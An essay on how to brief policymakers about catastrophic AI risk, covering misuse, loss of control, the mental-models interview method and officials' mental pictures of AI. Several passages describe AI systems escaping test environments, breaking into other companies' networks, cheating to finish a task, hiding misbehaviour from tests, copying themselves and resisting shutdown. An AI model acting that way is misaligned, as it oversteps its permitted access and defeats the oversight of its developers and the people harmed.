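# Communicating catastrophic AI risk to policymakers without distortion or alarm fatigue

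## What is being communicated, to whom, and how it goes wrong

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. In 2023 Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Since then a growing number of people have carried the warning to governments, including Leticia García Martínez, who briefs legislators for the campaign group ControlAI. A UK parliamentarian interrupted one of her explanations to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", and added that a person could go home very aware and still not know what to do. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez uses the exchange to show why briefers should mention next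 steps early.

Officials need to know roughly what might go wrong, how sure the experts are, which measures would lower the risk and which of those measures are feasible. "Officials" here means elected legislators, ministers, civil servants and the staff who help them make policy.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Deliberate misuse is the easiest route to explain. A person, group or state uses AI to do mass harm that would have been harder or impossible without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey guided in part by over 100 experts, describes systems that can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Would-be attackers still need materials, and nobody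 is sure how much that holds them back. Cyberattack is the other common example. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, Reddie, Stephenson and Lim explain that AI tools cut the time, money and skill an attack requires, and that even a limited breach can cascade through connected systems. The effects would have to spread very widely to count as a catastrophe in the sense above.

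Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' or governments' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and training can produce a goal they did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That mistake is harmless in a game, but a far more capable system with a misplaced goal might conceal its actions or resist shutdown because doing so would serve the goal. For that to end in disaster, the system would need the relevant abilities, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and a position from which it could do damage, such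 as access to a power grid or to large amounts of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the abilities, but its evidence stops in December 2025. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* still called the conditions that could trigger such risks "insufficiently understood".

A catastrophe could also come about with no attacker and no escaped system, through institutions that rely on AI and fail. As armed forces or governments hand over more of their judgement, decisions speed up and the people nominally in charge lose the time to check them. Something close to this happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, circulated across the US military, that a Chinese ship in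 the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst had used a language model to produce the report, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle complains that politicians and the press were too absorbed in rogue AI to notice. The complaint has some force. The World Internet Conference report, for instance, omits military uses by design, so an official who relied on it alone would miss this danger. Slower social damage, such as lost jobs or a growing dependence on AI advice, belongs in the same category, though it would have to compound for years before anyone could call it catastrophic.

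As of late 2026, the most capable AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision and match or beat humans on some tests of skilled work. During internal testing, models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, have unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks.

People who accept these facts still disagree about what they imply. Reddie, Stephenson and Lim sort them into camps. Some think AI is mostly hype and its present limits will last. Some expect a powerful but "normal" technology that firms and states absorb over decades. Others expect superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than humans, and doubt that anyone could control it. Officials often hold one of these views without having chosen it, and it affects how they interpret everything they hear afterwards. A warning about AI-run cyberattacks sounds exaggerated to someone in the hype camp,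 while someone who expects superintelligence may think it calls for an entirely new kind of regulation.

### The people who must decide

A British MP typically has three to five staff, many of them occupied with constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. These figures come from García Martínez's earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. With so few staff, these offices rarely have anyone who can spend a week reading about AI.

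Members of the US Congress are short of time too. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that when AI researchers' warnings of extinction reached Washington in September 2026, the House of Representatives had four sitting days left before a six-week recess and an election. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that "it would be a waste" to have staff learn about AI in depth when a new select committee could do that work instead.

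People this short of time rely on other people's judgement. García Martínez found that MPs engaged more readily once they saw colleagues they trusted doing so. Companies also offer their judgement, through lobbyists. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in the United States in 2024, according to a tally García Martínez quotes. A warning about AI therefore competes with the rest of an official's work and with arguments from well-staffed lobbying teams that the warning is exaggerated.

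An official's job determines what they can do with a warning. A backbench legislator can ask questions, speak, sign a statement, propose an amendment and vote, but cannot order anyone to do anything. Eleven British MPs from three parties took about the strongest step open to them when they sponsored an amendment on binding powers over catastrophic AI risk. The House had not considered it when *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, was written. A minister can direct a department and bring in a government bill, but needs the support of colleagues and the treasury and has to defend the result in public. A civil servant drafts the options the minister sees and often stays when the minister moves on, but cannot campaign for any of those options. The three need different briefings. The legislator needs an explanation short enough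 to repeat to a constituent, while the civil servant needs the evidence and its weak points. García Martínez's meetings were with legislators and their staff, so they are a poor guide to meetings with people who run departments.

### Four things that can happen to a warning

The best result is that the official believes what the evidence supports and understands where it is incomplete. Any difference between the official's beliefs and the evidence is distortion, which can mean too much alarm or too little.

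An incident in July 2026 shows how easily accounts of AI risk can overstate or understate it. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Headlines called the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, disagreed, saying in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that it had done what it was asked and had cheated to do it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers nonetheless described the episode as the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario, with limited immediate consequences. These accounts are compatible, because the system was not in revolt but OpenAI still failed to contain it. An official who remembers the incident as either a machine uprising or an ordinary software bug has the wrong picture.

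Dismissal is setting a warning aside without weighing its evidence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put the alarm down to "fear of data centers, fear of change", which offers a reason why people worry but doesn't address whether they are right to. Michael also argued that the free market and cooperation between industry and government could contain the harms, a claim that can be examined. *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (Claims Journal, 2026) notes that the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. An official who studies the evidence and finds it weak is disagreeing with the warning, and a communicator who treats every sceptic as dismissive will learn nothing from those who have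 weighed the evidence.

Overreaction is a response that is out of proportion to the evidence or that does not reduce the risk described. A bill before the US Congress would, as Solender describes it, require developers to build a human-activated "kill switch" into any AI system. If that wording is right, the requirement would cover many systems that threaten nobody. It might also do little against the system people fear most, one that had already copied itself to machines its developer does not control. Whether the bill is an overreaction depends on its details, but a measure like this can seem adequate to the danger without reducing it. A pause on advanced AI, which Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, is drastic but would be proportionate if the gravest warnings were well founded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench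 measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

Alarm fatigue occurs when earlier warnings, whether false or merely frequent, weaken people's response to new ones. It can look just like dismissal, but the cause is different. In the R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), published two weeks after Coxon's post, Marc Hyden compared the new fear to the Mayan calendar's supposed end of the world in 2012. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, argues that years of industry alarms have made the public suspicious. Neither writer offers data, so the two pieces show that people are making the argument but provide little evidence about whether anyone's response has weakened. The argument is also flawed because a prediction about the end of the decade cannot have failed by 2026.

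### Understanding, concern and support for a policy

Someone can understand a risk without being concerned about it, and be concerned without supporting any particular law. Understanding, concern and support are easy to confuse, partly because campaigners usually want all three.

Understanding a risk means being able to say how the harm would come about, what makes it more or less likely, and where experts disagree. An official who sees AI as a "normal technology" may be able to do all this without being worried. People can also be concerned about a risk they barely understand. García Martínez reports that some people assume an AI system must be conscious or evil before it can scheme against its developers. Someone who believes this may be badly frightened but wrong about the mechanism. People who share a concern may also favor different policies. After Coxon's post, members of Congress who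 agreed that something must be done proposed a kill switch, a pause, a new committee and a special session.

Lawmakers can support a measure without accepting the warning behind it. The committee Democrat who did not want to spend staff time on AI said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", but still favoured the select committee because it would save work. A count of supporters would not distinguish this lawmaker from someone who expects extinction.

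Most studies of messages about AI measure concern or support because a survey can ask about either in one question. Testing understanding means getting people to explain things in their own words and then marking the answers. Campaigns also have difficulty measuring understanding. ControlAI asks parliamentarians to back a public statement, and García Martínez treats that as a verifiable signal that they understand the issue and care about it. Signing is good evidence that they were willing to be seen supporting the statement, but they could have signed because they trusted a colleague or felt pressure from constituents. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports growing numbers calling for regulation, which also shows support rather than understanding.

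### Informing and advocating

A full account of catastrophic AI risk is long and hedged, and policymakers might listen to a shorter, more frightening one. Is it acceptable for a communicator to simplify or stress fear for that reason?

Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff take the stricter view in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. They write that risk communication "seeks to inform decisions, not manipulate them". They hold this view partly out of respect for people's right to understand the science that affects their choices, and partly out of prudence. If doctors talk about a vaccine's benefits and assume that these outweigh the risks, patients may feel betrayed when they learn the risks exist.

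Knowing how an AI system might escape control is not enough to decide what a country should give up to prevent it. Officials also have hospitals and wars to consider, and they answer to voters for how they balance these priorities. If every group of experts exaggerates its own danger to get onto the agenda, officials can no longer rank the dangers. And an official who was scared into a position has no arguments to defend it when a lobbyist challenges it.

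The case for advocacy starts with access. García Martínez argues that research seldom reaches those small offices unaided, while the companies are already there. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone within a few years, but presents the evidence evenly and recommends nothing, has also made a choice. We would think poorly of a doctor who found a tumour, handed over the scan and gave no advice. Withholding one's own conclusion can mislead listeners, while advocating openly lets them allow for bias. Advocates also don't have to distort the message. MPs and staffers warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The group kept the word because leading experts had used it, and more than 100 parliamentarians have signed.

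Both sides can agree not to lie, and both can accept simplification. "AI is grown, not built", a line García Martínez recommends, leaves out nearly everything about how training works, yet an official who later took a course on the subject would find it roughly right. The problem arises when a simplification leaves out uncertainty. García Martínez writes that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably", as though this were settled, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are all uncertain. A legislator who repeats the stronger line to a well-briefed minister will be presenting one side of an unresolved dispute as a finding, which is distortion even if a ban on superintelligence would be wise.

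Extinction is frightening even when described plainly, and communicators need not apologise for that. They go wrong when they choose a detail because it is frightening and leave out how likely it is.

A briefer who takes the stricter view of informing can still answer the parliamentarian. Morgan and Fischhoff want communicators to set out the expected costs, risks and benefits of specific choices. The briefer can explain what a written question or an amendment would probably achieve and what the objections are, then say which they would choose.

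## Finding out what an audience already believes: the mental-models method

A briefer who knows AI well still has to guess what an official doesn't know about it, and experts guess badly. In 1988, three leading specialists in risk communication wrote advice for chemical plant managers on how to compare risks in public, with 14 sample passages, some good and some bad. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University showed the passages to several groups of Americans, whose ratings bore no relation to the specialists' predictions. The specialists had read the literature carefully, and Morgan (1997), in *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values*, does not blame them. He concludes that even experienced professionals are poor at predicting how people will respond to a message about risk, and that the only remedy is to test it on people.

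Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the mental-models method to replace guessing about what an audience believes. A mental model is a person's understanding of what causes a danger, how it unfolds and what can be done about it. People interpret new information through the mental model they already have. Yet Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) complain in *Our Mental Models Approach* that communicators usually ask technical experts what the public should hear and then pass the draft around a committee for approval.

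### The diagram and the interviews

The method starts with an expert model, drawn as an influence diagram. Each factor that affects the outcome is a node. An arrow from one node to another means that knowing the first should change your prediction of the second. In their essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff give the example of an arrow from a person's age to severe COVID-19. The team builds the diagram from the scientific literature and conversations with experts, and keeps only what is relevant to a decision the audience faces.

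Experts tend to leave out factors outside their field. In Kenya, food-safety specialists could not see why poultry farmers rejected a disinfectant dip that would have reduced foodborne illness. Interviews showed that the farmers' customers feared the chemical and did not want to buy treated birds.

An interview lasts 30 to 90 minutes and moves from the general to the specific. The interviewer says "Tell me about radon", then repeats the person's own words and asks for more. Only when the person has nothing to add does the interviewer ask about exposure, effects and remedies. The order matters because a question can give people information they didn't have. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013), in *Assessing what to address in science communication*, describe interviews about smart electricity meters, which utilities were installing so that they could charge more at peak hours. Interviewees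 liked the meters because they expected advice on which appliances to turn off. An early question about peak pricing would have corrected that belief before the interviewer could record it.

Subject experts make poor interviewers. When the Carnegie Mellon team had engineering students ask friends about radon, the friends soon realised that the students knew a lot about it and started asking them questions. The team hired a public health nurse instead and trained her not to add information. Focus groups are quicker, but people in them tend to keep quiet about beliefs the others don't share. I expect this to be worse among politicians, who have more to lose from looking foolish in front of colleagues.

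Two people then code each transcript separately against the diagram. They record which factors the interviewee mentioned, omitted or seemed to misunderstand, and add codes for anything the diagram lacks. In a study of childhood vaccination, parents talked about protecting the vaccinated child but left out the protection that widespread vaccination gives everyone else. The coding exposed this gap even though nothing the parents said was false. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom treat 70% agreement between coders as relatively good for a complicated scheme.

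### How many interviews are enough

Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recommend 10 to 15 interviews, and Morgan estimates that new ideas stop appearing after about 20. Such small samples work because they are very likely to pick up common beliefs. If a third of an audience holds a belief and always mentions it when asked, the chance that at least one of 15 randomly chosen people brings it up is 1 − (2/3)^15, which is over 99%. For a belief held by one person in 20, the chance is only about 54%, so a dozen or so interviews will miss many rare beliefs.

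The same interviews provide very little information about how common a belief is. If five out of 15 randomly chosen people mention it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 62%. Interviewers usually pick people for variety instead, which makes the figure even less reliable. One early interviewee told Morgan's team that radiation leaked out of nuclear plants, travelled along the power lines and dripped off onto people. The team thought this was a serious problem until later studies showed that hardly anyone else believed it.

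The next step is to survey a larger sample, using the interviewees' wording in the questions. After interviews in which people blamed global warming on spray cans and the ozone hole, the team gave a questionnaire to 177 well-educated Americans. Most did not know that carbon dioxide was the main cause or that burning fossil fuels was its main source. A good survey also asks how sure people are of each true-or-false answer, on a scale from 50% (guessing) to 100%. Communicators need to address wrong beliefs that people hold confidently, as well as correct beliefs they hold weakly, because people may drop the latter when first challenged.

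A survey question can give away its answer, and people who read a false statement several times may later remember it as true. A survey written without interviews can also miss an important belief because nobody on the team thought to ask about it.

### Writing and testing the message

*Development and Evaluation of Communications*, a later chapter of the book, notes that the interviews and survey will reveal more errors and gaps than a short message can address. The best ones to address are those that are both common and likely to affect what people do. For example, correcting an official's belief that no law could make any difference is more urgent than clearing up confusion about how many parameters a model has.

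Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017), in *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, would also allow persuasion where one action is right for everybody, such as leaving a flood zone under a mandatory evacuation order. Where the right choice depends on a person's values, as with buying flood insurance, they want the message to inform people and let them decide. Most AI policy decisions look more like the choice about flood insurance.

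Testing begins with a few members of the audience, who read the draft aloud and say whatever they think as they read. Every evaluation Morgan's group ran this way found important problems. Experts then check the simplified version, since a change that helps readers can make a sentence wrong, and the draft may go back and forth several times. The last step is a trial comparing readers with a control group.

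### Radon in homes

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mailed hundreds of thousands of copies of a citizen's guide that told householders to measure the radon in their homes.

The Carnegie Mellon interviews, and the survey that followed, found that about a third of Americans thought radon contaminated a house permanently. Morgan calls this belief reasonable. People had heard of long-lived nuclear waste and lingering pesticides, and nobody had told them that radon's decay products vanish quickly. But the belief made the EPA's advice look pointless. Someone who measured and found a problem would expect to be stuck with it and to have to decide whether to tell a buyer, so they might rationally prefer not to know.

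The guide needed to add that a householder can fix the problem. Morgan's team briefed the EPA at length about the misbelief before the agency published a second version. Morgan calls the new guide "much-improved", but he does not list the changes, and he is not a neutral judge because his own team had advised on the text.

Better evidence comes from brochures the researchers wrote themselves. *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994) compared three radon brochures using think-aloud sessions, practical problems and a true-or-false test that let people express doubt. Students who read brochures made with the mental-models method learned more than those who read the alternative. A companion study compared the new brochures with seven others on radon and found that they covered no more of the subject but were better organised.

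### How well the method works

The best overview is *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a scoping review, which is a preliminary survey meant to show whether a fuller one would be worthwhile. It screened 2,504 references from a February 2014 literature search and found over 100 papers that had applied the method, but only 12 that had also written a message and tested it. Eleven of the 12 measured knowledge, and most found an improvement. Five of the 12 assigned people to groups at random.

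The review's summary is more positive than its detailed results. It says all 12 messages were tested against a control, but the results section reports controls for only eight. The other four studies compared versions of the same message, measured people before and after the message, or checked whether people did better than chance. The reviewers also write that every study found some benefit, but in their table, one of the two best-designed studies, a German trial of contraceptive brochures, found no difference in knowledge, attitudes or intentions.

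The second strong trial gave American teenage girls an interactive video about sexually transmitted diseases. They learned no more than girls who got a book or a brochure, but six months later the girls in the comparison groups were twice as likely to have been diagnosed with one. This is better evidence for the video than for the mental-models method, because the researchers had written the book to contain the same information, so the format may have made the difference.

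In many of the studies, the researchers wrote both the message and the test, which favours the message. Only four studies tested the message on the people it was meant for, and none of the 12 tested one on officials. Studies that find no effect are also less likely to be published. I think the studies are fair evidence that the method produces messages people learn from, but weak evidence that people learn more from them than from a competent message written in a week. The case for the interviews is stronger, because a survey of physicists would never have uncovered the belief about permanent contamination.

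### A diagram for loss of control

A simple expert model of loss of control might have eight factors, set out in a table. This illustration is based on the account in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A real model would need a literature review and an expert panel.

| Factor | What it covers | Arrows lead to | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | What governments require of developers | Testing, access | Partly: which rules would work |
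| Competition | How hard companies race one another | Testing, access | Partly: how much it cuts corners |
| Capability | Whether the system could evade or resist people | Detection, stopping | Yes: how far and how fast it will grow |
| Goals | Whether training produced aims nobody intended | Loss of control | Yes: how likely dangerous aims are |
| Testing | How well developers examine a system before using it | Detection | Partly: how much tests can reveal |
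| Access | Which networks, money and machines the system can reach | Stopping, loss of control | Little |
| Detection | Whether people notice misbehaviour in time | Stopping | Partly: whether a capable system could hide it |
| Stopping | Whether people can shut the system down or correct it | Loss of control | Yes: whether this works on a system more capable than they are |

The interviewer would keep the table out of sight and might use three prompts, in this order:

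1. "What comes to mind when you think about dangers from AI?"
2. "You mentioned [the person's own words]. Can you tell me more about how that would happen?"
3. "Some people talk about losing control of an AI system. What would make that more likely, or less?"

The interviewer has to save the third prompt for later because it introduces an idea. Once an official has heard it, the interviewer can't tell whether the official would have raised the subject unprompted.

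Suppose a legislator answers the first prompt as follows. The answer is invented.

> "I suppose the worry is that one day it wakes up and decides it doesn't need us. But the companies test for that sort of thing, and if it came to it you'd switch it off at the wall. The trouble is they're all racing each other. And frankly, if I raised it in the chamber I'd sound like a crank."

A coder would mark competition, testing and stopping as present. "Wakes up" probably belongs under goals, with a note of a possible misunderstanding, because a system can pursue an unintended goal without being conscious. The phrase might also be a figure of speech, so the interviewer should use the second prompt to find out, without offering an explanation.

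Rules, access, capability and detection are missing at this stage. The gap at access matters most, because it makes the remark about the wall socket sound sensible. Someone who had thought about a system running in several data centres, or copying itself to other machines, would not expect one switch to be enough. The legislator also mentions a race but does not connect it to testing, so they may not see that a hurried company could test less. A briefer could address both gaps in a couple of minutes.

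The diagram doesn't include the legislator's fear of sounding like a crank. This fear gets a new code, as the Kenyan customers' fear of the chemical did, because it affects whether the legislator will act and few AI researchers would think to list it.

Suppose a second coder reads "doesn't need us" as a remark about capability and leaves the goals factor blank. The coders agree on six of the eight factors, or 75%. But each marked half the factors as present, so chance alone would produce 50% agreement. The usual correction for chance gives (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, or half the possible improvement on chance. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom suggest merging categories that coders can't tell apart. But officials need to distinguish what a system could do from what it would tend to do, so here it would be better to keep both categories and write a clearer coding rule.

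### When experts dispute the diagram

The method assumes that the expert model is more accurate than the audience's. With radon, the team could call a householder's belief wrong because physicists agreed about the half-lives. But the assumption isn't justified for much of the loss-of-control diagram. People who consider AI mostly hype think capability will stall before the other factors matter, while those who expect superintelligence doubt that it will be possible to stop it at all.

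In *Risk Perceptions* (1997), Bostrom explains how experts come to disagree. Some disagree because they measure risk differently. An expert who goes by average deaths will rate a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths as equal to 100 certain deaths, while one who looks at the worst case will not. Experts also fit ambiguous evidence to what they already thought, and trust their own analyses too much. Where they work may matter too. Bostrom cites a survey in which university scientists saw greater risks in nuclear power and its waste than scientists working as business consultants did. The survey doesn't show which group was right, but a panel made up entirely of AI company staff or entirely of campaigners would be a bad idea.

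On contested subjects, Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin recommend a panel with opposing views, and confidentiality so that experts can disagree with their employer or their field. This should produce a diagram that reflects what the experts really think, even if they don't all agree with it. The team can keep a single diagram and mark the disputed arrows if the experts accept the same factors but differ over how strong the arrows are. Two diagrams would be more accurate if they disagree about which factors to include.

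The coding then has to change too. An answer that contradicts what all sides accept is an error, but one that some experts would defend shows at most a gap in knowledge, if the official doesn't know that other experts disagree. For example, it is an error to say that a single wall switch can always stop a system spread over several sites, because nobody on the panel would defend that view. Experts do disagree about whether people could eventually track down and stop a very capable system, so an official who says "probably" has taken a position that some of them hold.

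Showing where experts disagree makes officials' understanding harder to score. Hiding the disputes is worse, because the communicator then measures how far officials agree with the communicator's own camp. Someone still has to decide who counts as an expert, though formal selection procedures make that choice more transparent.

### Officials as interviewees

*The Limits of Science Communication?*, a reply to Kara Morgan and Fischhoff in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that such close engagement cannot scale up to the general public or to global risks. This objection applies less to officials, because a national legislature has only hundreds of members, and a group that can already get meetings could arrange 15 interviews. The survey would be harder. When researchers mailed questionnaires to small British firms that used hazardous chemicals, only 7% to 12% came back, and legislators'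 offices are at least as busy. The interviewer should also be someone other than the briefer, who has come to explain and will find it hard not to correct a wrong answer.

Officials have taken part in mental-models research. Morss and colleagues, whose work the scoping review cites, studied how forecasters, public officials and broadcasters in Boulder, Colorado, thought about flash floods. They identified a need for messages that warn people enough without prompting needless precautions. Mayer and Bruine de Bruin (2014), in *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications*, adapted the method to public decisions about emerging technologies.

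None of these is a full mental-models study of officials on catastrophic AI risk. The scoping review's search ended in February 2014, so it would have missed any later study. Without such a study, briefers must rely on looser evidence about what officials believe, such as meeting notes and general surveys.

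## How officials form their picture of AI risk

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians about AI and judged that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with it. Most had occasionally used a chatbot for small tasks, such as help with a speech. The figure is an impression from meetings with members who had agreed to hear about AI, so those who ignored the invitation may know even less. Despite knowing little about AI, some of those briefed had firm ideas about what it could do and who would step in if it became dangerous.

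### What officials have said about AI

The most direct surveys of officials are now dated. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. In the first survey, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. Across both surveys, 83% expected AI to bring more surveillance over the coming decades and 69% expected more misinformation, while about a quarter answered "don't know" when asked about international conflict or great-power war. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI. National legislators in 2026 may think quite differently from these local officials, who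 answered when AI was far weaker.

State governments have left a more detailed record. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 US state AI committees that had published one, mostly in 2023 and 2024. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it discussed AI's benefits in a given field, and scored its discussion of risks the same way. On government services, the reports earned 83% of the available points for benefits and 58% for risks. No committee mentioned any risks of AI in agriculture.

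The researchers then compared the risks in the reports with a database of 65 documents about AI risk. Committees and experts gave similar attention to misinformation, which comes up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the documents. But 48% of the documents discuss AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, and none of the committee reports do. Only three of the 18 reports mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the documents. (The count of three comes from the paper's table. The 13% given in its text doesn't correspond to a whole number of reports.) The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because they chose documents whose purpose is to catalogue risks. That could explain lower figures for the reports on every risk, but it doesn't explain why the committees covered misinformation about as often as the documents did and left out the central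 mechanism of loss of control.

By April 2026, some members of Congress were raising AI risk themselves. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable with AI executives and academics on 16 April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Other members asked about federal staff typing sensitive data into chatbots, AI-made pornography of real people, and how a congressional district could attract AI firms. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a military AI might block lethal action on moral grounds. Crane and McGuire both feared losing control of AI. But a developer could satisfy McGuire by building systems that obey every order, which would make deliberate misuse easier. Members who attend a roundtable on AI probably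 think about it more than their colleagues do.

### Using a chatbot

Officials who use AI themselves get first-hand evidence that a briefing cannot give them. Anyone who has drafted letters with a chatbot knows that it writes fluently and sometimes makes things up, and will be harder to mislead with a sales pitch that claims perfect accuracy.

People generalise from their own experience with chatbots. A staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" That may have been a fair description of one person's experience in 2024 or early 2025, but it is a poor guide to late-2026 systems, which can work for hours unaided. Nothing prompts a busy person to repeat the test. Even an up-to-date chatbot only shows how a finished product behaves when asked for help. The user learns nothing about how the same model would behave with network access,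 a long task and nobody watching, or about models the developer has not released.

People who like using AI also tend to see less danger in it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that 68% of people who strongly agreed AI would make life easier saw it as an opportunity, and 15% saw it as a risk. Among those who strongly disagreed, more than 65% saw it as a risk. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public who used generative AI more were less inclined to think that an AI with experiences of its own would be especially dangerous. People who already like the technology presumably use it more, so neither result shows that using AI makes people less worried about it.

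### Comparisons with other technologies

Some of the legislators García Martínez met took AI seriously because of social media. Companies had put a product in front of billions of people before anyone understood its effects, and governments reacted late. Others drew the opposite lesson, that a state that can't get suicide videos taken off the internet has no hope of managing something as powerful as AI. García Martínez answers that this is why governments must act now, since nobody can uninvent a technology after its release. That is slightly overstated, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, although nobody can recall one whose files are already public. Speed is a bigger weakness of the comparison. Social media did its harm gradually, which left time to argue about it, and an official who expects AI to follow the same course will count on having that time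 again.

The 2023 extinction statement put AI beside nuclear war, which invites a comparison with nuclear weapons. The signatories were describing how much priority the risk deserves, not how it works. The comparison is useful because it shows that rival states can push each other towards a danger none of them wants, and that enemies can still reach agreements. But a warhead has no goals, and making one takes rare material and usually a government. Companies build AI, sell it to the public, and can copy a finished model cheaply. An official who is thinking of warheads will look for a hostile user and may miss the possibility that the developer loses control. They may also expect too much of inspection, because inspectors can count missiles, but a model's files fit on a few hard drives. The specialised chips used to train large models are easier to count, so comparing chips with enriched uranium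 is more useful than comparing AI with bombs.

Officials who think of AI as ordinary software misjudge how it can be repaired, though they are right that it runs on machines somebody owns and that limits on access help. When a tax system miscalculates, an engineer can find the faulty line of code and change it, but a trained model has no such line. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in a podcast that García Martínez quotes that people understood perhaps 3% of how these systems work. Developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, but then they have to work out whether the misbehaviour has gone or has merely stopped appearing in tests.

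State committees preferred grander comparisons. According to Migineishvili and colleagues, Illinois's committee likened generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and Massachusetts's invoked the space race. The comparison to electricity conveys well how many parts of life AI may affect, but it also makes adoption seem inevitable, as if the state could decide only how fast to proceed. New Jersey's committee wrote that the learning curve was "too steep to allow delay". The committees' reports hardly mention the option of slowing down or refusing to adopt AI.

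García Martínez compares AI, for legislators, with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before the public uses them. This rule is easy to understand without technical knowledge. But AI developers have no test for loss of control equivalent to loading a bridge with several times the weight it will carry. Someone who doesn't know this may imagine a licensing scheme like the one for medicines, when a strict version of the rule would halt the most advanced development until somebody invented such a test. The comparison can also lead a short meeting to drift into a conversation about bridges.

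Officials also assume that AI companies work like other companies. One parliamentarian said that if a system posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it: "That is what boards are for!" Boards do have that power, but they may struggle to use it. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave. Within five days the company had agreed to take him back and to replace most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal. A board that tried to halt a dangerous project could meet the same resistance, although the OpenAI dispute was not about halting one. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always function perfectly. Few people would say they do, and it would be more informative to explain why this safeguard might fail. Directors rely on executives for their information, and a board that stops a project may expect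 a competitor to continue it.

### Fiction

In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether such a thing could happen. The general investigated and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fred Kaplan, who tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016), traces a 1984 presidential directive on computer security to that question. Forty years later, Joe Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain and found much more to worry about.

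The film was useful to Reagan because he checked it with someone who knew the subject. Stories can make a neglected possibility vivid, and some get the outline right by showing a machine that pursues its objective in ways its makers never intended. But a plot needs a villain, so the machine usually has a personality and a grudge, and it tends to reveal itself early enough for people to fight back.

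This may explain the belief, which García Martínez encountered in briefings, that only a conscious or evil machine can scheme. A chess program feels nothing when it sacrifices a pawn to trap your queen. Officials who believe that scheming requires consciousness will wait for evidence of consciousness, which nobody knows how to test for, and may dismiss evidence from the tests of behaviour that researchers can run.

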